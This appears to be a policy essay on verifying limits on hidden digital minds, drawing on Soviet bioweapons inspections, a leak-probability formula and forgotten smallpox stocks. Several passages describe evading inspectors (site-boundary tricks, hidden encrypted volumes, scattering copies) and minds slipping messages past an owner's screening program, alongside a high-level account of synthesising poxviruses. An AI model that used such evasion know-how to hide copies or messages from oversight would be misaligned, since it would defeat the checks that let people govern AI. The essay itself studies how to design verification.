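The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or producing germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it at once. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites and reports that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. At its height Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the military's own biological sites another 15,000.

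In 1979 an accident gave outsiders a glimpse of the programme. Staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Anthrax spores drifted over the area. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths from a release that may have contained only a few milligrams of spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

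Anthrax rarely infects the lungs naturally, so an outbreak of lung infections would have pointed to a weapons plant. Western analysts suspected such a plant because a military biological facility stood just upwind of the victims. But they could not infer a network of 52 sites from one accident, and Davis recalls that a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous" that year. The British weapons inspector David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of worrying intelligence, but not enough for their leaders to confront Moscow.

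### What the defectors changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He had worked on a strain of plague that antibiotics could not treat, and he told The Spectator (1993) that he left because he was disgusted and wanted to help stop the programme. He could explain what the buildings were for, and his account persuaded President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher to challenge the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, directly.

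Soviet officials kept lying anyway. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal papers from those months. In January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed slightly more openness about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. In May the Politburo member in charge of military industry gave Gorbachev himself a misleading account of the programme.

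British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991, choosing them because Pasechnik knew them well. Long negotiations over the terms had given the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said a sealed milling machine was for grinding salt.

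The second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, had been a senior deputy director of Biopreparat. Russian President Yeltsin had admitted to the weapons work in April 1992 and banned it. After Alibek defected later that year, Britain and the United States were confident enough to challenge Yeltsin's government about work they believed was continuing.

### How the inspections broke down

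In September 1992 the three countries agreed that Russia would open any non-military biological site to visitors at any time. Inspectors visited four sites in 1993 and 1994. Two of these shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but Russia treated buildings with different legal owners as separate sites, even inside the same fence. It would open the neighbouring buildings only if the inspectors gave up visits elsewhere. The inspectors still found evidence of weapons work since 1975 at three of the sites, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and chambers for testing germs in the air.

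Inspectors never got into the military sites. Talks on how to visit them came to dominate the process, and Russia refused access. The visits also had to be mutual, which created opposition in the West. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Gore had to intervene before it would admit a Russian team.

An authority inspecting for hidden minds could face the same dispute over boundaries, because several companies often rent space in one data centre. If each company's space counted as a separate site, an owner could keep the minds in another company's space. A licensing law could prevent this by defining a site as everything behind one fence or on one power supply.

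### Why states gave up the protocol

Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The chairman's draft of March 2001 would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites and accept some random visits to them. In serious cases, one country could have demanded an investigation of another. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and most other countries were unwilling to continue negotiating without the United States.

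According to Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that visits would put companies' secrets at risk and had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" in a guilty country. Such a country could work at sites that it had no duty to declare. Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation, adds in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that equipment in a single room could make enough germs for a devastating attack, and that almost all of this equipment also has peaceful uses. A country does not need a stockpile, because it can take over a vaccine factory and grow what it wants within days.

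Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, replies that the protocol was never supposed to catch every cheat. Visits would raise suspicions or settle them, and intelligence agencies could then concentrate on the doubtful sites. Visits would also make cheating harder. A commercial plant is the best cover for a weapons programme, but a government that had to declare the plant and admit visitors would probably move the work somewhere secret, which is riskier. Rosenberg also accuses Washington of demanding exemptions and a ban on sampling during visits, then complaining that the draft was weak.

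Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because Russia, China and Iran made demands Western countries could not accept. One Russian proposal would have barred investigators from considering evidence from defectors, the kind of evidence that had exposed the Soviet programme. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* agrees that hard-line developing countries wanted a protocol no more than Washington did. Jez Littlewood, a British scholar whose book Tucker reviews in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, thinks the draft was less complete than its supporters said but stronger than its critics claimed.

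In December 2001, the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before a conference was due to close (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system, and Dando and Whitby find it hard to avoid concluding that two decades have been wasted (2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*).

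The visits to Russia support both sides. Inspectors found strong evidence despite obstruction, as Rosenberg would expect, but they already knew from Pasechnik where to look. Random visits would probably have found much less. When equipment is dual-use and leaves few traces, the chance of detection depends heavily on how many people have to know the secret.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret lasts. Suppose N people know it, and each has a small probability p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats the chance that at least one does not, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as a yearly rate of exposure. After t years,

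chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had revealed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study's withholding of syphilis treatment from black men, and the FBI's faulty forensic work. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The surveillance case, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, gives the lowest value of p, about 4.09 in a million.

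With that value, 30,000 people have a yearly exposure rate of about 0.115, and over 20 years the chance of exposure is

1 − exp(−20 × 0.115) ≈ 90%.

For three people it is about 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

Readers soon found a mistake in how Grimes had applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die. Grimes had used only the number still alive at the end, so on some curves the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time. One reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the changing rate year by year. The results for groups of constant size, including the two above, stay the same.

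The correction matters for a growing company. If the number of people who know a secret rises steadily from zero to 1,000 over ten years, the corrected formula gives a 2% chance of exposure, while the original formula gives 4% if the final 1,000 is used.

A more serious objection is that all three secrets came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are. The three cases also have little in common. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the surveillance agency as insiders, though far fewer people probably knew about the programme, and this would make his estimate of p too low. If only 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his estimate is more likely too low than too high, but three cases are too few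 to tell.

The Soviet programme is a useful test because Grimes did not use it to set p. With 65,000 insiders, the formula gives a 50% chance of exposure within three years and about a 98% chance within 16, roughly the time from Biopreparat's founding to Pasechnik's defection. The secret lasted much longer than the formula predicts. Many employees may have known only about their own small part, and Soviet citizens could not easily travel abroad or talk to reporters. Even so, military scientists let details slip to Biopreparat colleagues while working or relaxing together, according to CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University. If the chance of exposure reached 50% only after 16 years, p was about 0.7 in a million, a sixth of Grimes's figure.

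### How many people would know about a hidden mind

The table applies the formula to hidden minds, using the lowest and highest values of p from Grimes's three cases. It assumes the owner's staff would leak about as often as the people in those cases.

| People who know | Exposed within 20 years, lowest p | Exposed within 20 years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.5% |
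| 100 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A state or company running thousands of digital minds needs people to buy, install and cool the accelerators, but most of them would not have to know what the chips were running. A scientist who grows plague bacteria, by contrast, would almost certainly know what they are. A company with 1,000 employees might therefore need to tell only ten of them, and the chance of exposure over 20 years would then be between 0.08% and 5%.

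One person running one mind at home needs no staff. If 1,000 people each did this separately, the formula predicts that between zero and five of them would give themselves away within 20 years. Each exposure would reveal one mind and lead investigators to nobody else.

An authority could try to raise p with a whistleblower programme, though Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Rewards and protection from prosecution might help, as might a rule that investigators must consider evidence from people who had no permission to speak. Russia wanted the opposite in the biological weapons talks.

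### Whether the mind itself could report

A hidden mind may have the strongest reason of any witness to speak. Suppose ten people secretly run 5,000 minds that can contact outsiders, and each person and mind leaks at Grimes's lowest rate. Counting the minds as insiders raises the number of insiders from 10 to 5,010 and the chance of exposure within 20 years from 0.08% to 33%. Minds that run fast would have even more opportunities to leak per calendar year.

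This probably overstates their value as informants, because the formula assumes that insiders decide independently. An owner could test many candidates, keep one that never tries to report, and copy it 5,000 times. Copies in the same situation would tend to make the same choice, so all 5,000 might be little more likely to produce a report than one would. The owner could also run fake inspections to see which minds talk, then erase those.

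A mind could report only if it could get a message out. If its owner sells its writing, the mind could slip a plea for help into the text, but the owner could have another program screen the text first. If the owner cuts the computer off from every network and lets nobody else near it, the mind cannot report. The owner also controls everything the mind perceives, so it might not know that it is unlicensed, or even that it is software.

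An authority that received a plea would still have to decide whether to believe it. Any chatbot can write that it is a prisoner, and pranksters could send millions of such messages. The authority could ask for details it can check, such as the owner's name or the serial numbers of the chips, but an isolated mind may know neither.

Minds would also need to trust the authority. Pasechnik could expect asylum in Britain, but a mind that expected officials to delete it as an illegal copy would have good reason to stay silent. The law could promise a safe computer to run on to every mind that reports its owner. The waiting period for votes would have to apply to these minds too, or an owner could get a hidden population to report itself just before an election.

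## Smallpox stocks: stored copies that no inspection can rule out

A stored copy of a digital mind cannot report its owner, because it isn't running. Anyone searching for stored copies would face much the same problem as the health officials who tried to find every laboratory sample of smallpox. A vial of the virus is small and does nothing in storage, but one vial could start an epidemic.

### From 75 laboratories to two

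Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratory samples could still bring it back. In 1978, ten months after the Somali case, there was an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

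WHO had started looking for samples in 1975. Fenner and colleagues (1988), in *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, explain that officials wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched the medical literature for anyone who had published work on the virus. They learned of 75 laboratories that held it, and WHO asked nearly all of them to destroy their samples or hand them over. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell to 18 by July 1977, seven by the end of 1979 and two by the end of 1983. One was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other in Moscow. The Russian stock is now near Novosibirsk.

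WHO took governments at their word. Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, wrote in *Why we still need smallpox* (2011) that nobody had ever tried to verify that countries had complied. Fenner and colleagues report that virologists in several laboratories declared in good faith that they had no smallpox and then found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. Laboratories rarely clean out their freezers completely, and once the staff who worked with a virus have left, those who remain may not know it is there.

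### Twelve cardboard boxes

On 1 July 2014, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who was clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found 12 unclaimed cardboard boxes on a shelf in the back corner. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox.

The labels on the vials dated from 1946 to 1964, according to an FDA review (2016). The building opened in 1968, so somebody must have moved the vials there, but the FDA could not establish who or when. The scientist had been using the room since 1992. No single person was responsible for its contents, and the FDA had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003 when new American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported that early tests showed signs of viral growth from two of the six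 vials. The CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

Unlike Iraq in the 1980s, the United States was not hiding anything. It already had one of the two authorised stocks and little reason to want six more vials. Similar stocks had turned up in eastern Europe in the 1990s and at an institute in Bern, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, which brings the number of forgotten stocks to at least five. There were probably more, since people who found old samples used to simply sterilise them, the virologist Peter Jahrling told the magazine. He doubted that even a thorough search would find everything: "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it."

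WHO's inspectors visit only the two official smallpox stocks. They inspected the Russian stock in November 2025, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. They inspected the American stock in the spring of 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). These visits show that the known samples are stored safely, but not whether others exist.

### A virus from mail-order DNA

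In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published a way to make a virus without a sample. The researchers ordered pieces of DNA that matched the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and joined them. They put the result into cells infected with another related virus, which supplied the machinery the DNA needed, and the cells produced infectious horsepox. The work reportedly cost about $100,000.

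In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), accept that the same method could produce smallpox and that guarding the known stocks is therefore no longer enough. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters. At two bits per letter, it takes up 47 kilobytes, less than most photographs. More than 45 versions of it are public.

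Experts disagree about how hard it would be to recreate smallpox. A scientific group quoted in WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) thought that a skilled technician, or undergraduates who worked with viruses, could do it in a fairly simple laboratory. Noyce and Evans say that it takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They had made horsepox, a related virus, but they were also defending their decision to publish. The task is getting easier, since by their figures the cost of making genes fell about 250-fold in ten years. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox*, conclude that the ability to recreate smallpox will remain whatever controls governments adopt.

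### Why the last stocks still exist

In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy the remaining virus in June 1999, but they have kept postponing it. Supporters of destruction say scientists can work from the genome and manufacturers can make vaccines without the live virus. Asher notes that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. Opponents want to keep testing drugs and vaccines against the real virus, partly because somebody may have a hidden sample.

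For now, the opponents have prevailed. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee agreed by consensus that research still needed the virus, and in 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping it. The next review is due by 2029. The research also helps against mpox, a related disease that is still spreading. WHO's *Progress reports* mention rare cases of mpox becoming resistant to the antiviral drug tecovirimat during long treatment.

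Synthesis weakens the arguments both for destroying the stocks and for keeping them. Destroying them would no longer make the virus extinct for good, but scientists who needed it later could also rebuild it. Destruction would still prevent an escape or theft from the two laboratories.

### How large a mind file is

A stored copy of a digital mind would be much larger than a virus genome, but most versions would still be easy to hide. A mind at the low end of the estimates, small enough to fit in the memory of one H100, would take up at most 80 gigabytes. Large AI models are bigger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, takes up about 0.7 terabytes (TB) because it has 671 billion parameters, most stored in one byte each. The table also includes two of the earlier estimates for an emulated brain.

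| Stored copy | Size | What could hold it today |
|---|---|---|
| Low-estimate mind | 80 GB | A fingernail-sized 1 TB memory card, with room for 12 |
| AI system the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 TB | One such card |
| Emulated brain, one byte per synapse | 100 TB | One large solid-state drive, or six 18 TB tapes |
| Emulated brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons | 8,000 TB | 66 such drives, or 445 tapes |

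The drive in the table is a 122 TB model, about the size of a deck of cards, that the American company Solidigm announced in 2024. Sending 100 TB over a home connection at 60 million bits a second would take five months, and an internet provider might notice, but an owner could mail the drive instead.

Nobody could hide the raw brain scan used to make an emulation this way. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain and produced 1,400 TB of data. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce about 1.7 billion TB. An authority might therefore notice somebody making a new emulation, even if it could never find the finished file.

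### What an inspector could learn from a disk

A solid-state drive stores data as trapped electric charge, and a tape stores it as magnetised spots. Neither needs electricity to keep its contents, which is why a stored copy leaves no signature. But the charge in a drive slowly leaks away, and makers typically rate tapes for about 30 years, so an owner has to recopy the file occasionally.

People have kept smallpox alive in a similar way. Fenner and colleagues describe practitioners in northern China who inoculated people with material from smallpox patients, which they stored with honey in sealed jars and refreshed by infecting a family member each year. The practice caused outbreaks in the 1960s, years after the region's last reported cases, and WHO did not hear about them until 1984.

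An inspector who found the drive might still be unable to tell what was on it. Modern encryption scrambles a file with a secret key, and nobody knows a practical way to distinguish the result from random data without that key. A common key length allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. The data could be a mind, a company's accounts or random numbers used to wipe an old disk. Ordinary phones and laptops also encrypt their contents, so unreadable data is hardly evidence of a hidden mind.

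A government can make it a crime to withhold an encryption key, as Britain does when police properly demand one. But a person who wiped a disk with random numbers has no key to give and no easy way to prove it. A guilty owner may have a more convincing answer than an innocent one, because some programs can hide one encrypted area inside the apparently empty space of another. The owner can then hand over the password to the outer area, which contains only harmless files such as holiday photographs.

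### Finding every copy

An owner who erases a file in front of an inspector proves only that this copy is gone, just as the CDC could destroy six smallpox vials without learning whether others existed. A proof that a machine has erased its memory likewise can't show whether copies exist elsewhere.

Suppose an owner hides ten copies in different places, and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The search will almost certainly find at least one copy, which is enough to prosecute the owner. But the chance that it finds all ten is only

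0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

With 20 copies, it falls to 12%. Making more copies therefore increases the owner's risk of being caught, but also the chance that at least one copy of the mind survives.

Quantum physics offers a way to prove deletion for some files. Broadbent and Islam (2020), in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion*, designed a scheme in which the sender encodes part of an encrypted message in quantum particles, such as photons. A photon can carry a bit in either of two ways, and measuring it in one way destroys a bit carried in the other. The scheme works as follows:

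1. The sender encodes the bits needed to unlock the message in one way, and mixes in check bits encoded in the other. The recipient does not know which photons are which.
2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the way that suits the check bits, which destroys the bits needed to unlock the message.
3. The recipient sends the results back, and the sender compares them with the original check bits.

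A recipient who measured the photons the other way to keep the message would get each check bit right only half the time. With 20 check bits, the chance of passing would be 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The recipient also can't copy the photons first, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If the results pass, the recipient cannot read the message even after learning the key. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2023) extended the idea to several other kinds of encryption, including one that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

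The proof works only if the recipient did not have the key before deleting the message. Anyone who has already unlocked the message can save it as ordinary data and still pass the test. Today's AI models are ordinary data, as a mind running on ordinary chips would be, and copying ordinary data leaves no trace. The proof also doesn't cover copies that the sender kept.

Certified deletion might suit a company that stores encrypted backups for other people and later has to prove it deleted one. Even this use would require better equipment, because backups have to last for years and record-setting experiments have kept quantum states intact only for hours.

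### What dormant copies do to a cap

A stored copy affects how quickly someone can exceed a cap. If an owner has no computers yet, the time to reach N hidden minds is roughly

time to obtain a stored copy + N × h / r,

where h is the number of accelerators each mind needs and r is the number the owner can acquire per month. Without a stored copy, the owner might spend months training an AI system, or years scanning a brain. With one, the first term is zero, and only hardware limits the growth.

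Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China in 2024 works out to about 14,000 chips a month. At that rate, an owner with a stored copy of a mind would need about 18 months to get enough chips for the 250,000 hidden voters in the earlier election example, under the low estimate of chips per mind. Under the high estimate of 1,000 chips per mind, it would take about 1,500 years.

One stored file can start any number of instances, so the number of copies doesn't matter much. If police seize 1,000 accelerators running hidden minds but miss a memory card that holds a copy, the owner can start again as soon as new chips arrive.

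### Ban, register or accept

Lawmakers could ban unlicensed stored copies, as Canada bans possession of smallpox. A ban would let courts punish anyone caught with a copy and might deter cautious people. But nobody could verify that people were obeying it, and it would make criminals of people who had forgotten an old backup. Severe penalties might also lead people who find such a backup to delete it secretly, which for a digital mind could mean killing someone. The FDA scientist who found the smallpox vials reported them within the hour. A law on stored copies should make reporting just as easy and should not punish anyone who promptly hands in a forgotten file.

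A register of licensed minds' backups would be better than a ban, since under a ban a broken machine could end a life that a copy would have saved. The FDA's reforms after 2014 suggest three rules for the register: one named person should be responsible for each store, departing staff should transfer or destroy what they hold, and inspectors should make unannounced checks. The authority could also encrypt each backup with a key split between itself and the mind's chosen guardian, so that a thief could not run a stolen copy.

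A register would still be incomplete, like WHO's list of laboratories. Digital fingerprints might help identify illegal copies, but an owner could easily change a copy's fingerprint by altering the file, and running the mind for an hour changes it anyway.

The remaining option is to accept that stored copies will exist and to control the hardware that could run them. For viruses, Noyce and Evans similarly recommend regulating the products of synthesis instead of trying to stop the technology. WHO recommends that nobody outside the two official laboratories hold more than 20% of the smallpox genome as DNA, although anyone can download the whole sequence. Companies that make DNA also check orders against known pathogens. These controls apply at the step where somebody uses the information to make a virus. The equivalent step for a digital mind is loading its file onto a chip.

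Controlling hardware is the best of the three against large hidden populations, because 250,000 minds need many chips. It is weak against an owner who wants only one victim, because no registry is likely to include every chip. I would combine hardware controls with a register of lawful backups, and make it an offence to knowingly keep an unregistered copy. Verifiers should plan as if every determined violator already has a copy of the file.

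### Deleting someone who could resume

Some people objected to destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus because they believed humans should not knowingly make a living thing extinct. Fenner and colleagues thought this concern was misplaced and asked only whether science still needed the virus. That approach is reasonable for a virus, which has no interests, but not for a digital mind.

If a stored copy is the only record of someone who has already lived, deleting it is much like killing a person under anaesthetic who would otherwise wake up. The victim would feel nothing but lose the rest of their life. Deletion seems less serious if an identical copy exists elsewhere, though the two stop being identical as soon as one of them runs. A copy that has never been run is harder to judge, because deleting it may be closer to deciding not to have a child. An official holding an encrypted drive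 could not tell which of these cases applied.

Some people already favour keeping such files as a precaution. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A ban on storage would prohibit this unless it made an exception.

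An authority that seized illegal copies could keep them instead of deleting them. At an assumed $100 per tape, storing a 100 TB emulation would cost about $600, plus a new set of tapes every few decades. But the authority would still have to decide whether the emulated person may run again. It would have to reserve some places under the cap for rescued minds or, when the cap was full, leave those minds switched off indefinitely. If it guaranteed every rescued mind a place, someone who wanted more minds in the world could create them illegally and report them. The authority could make this less attractive by giving the former owner no control over the rescued minds and deducting their places from any licences the owner held.
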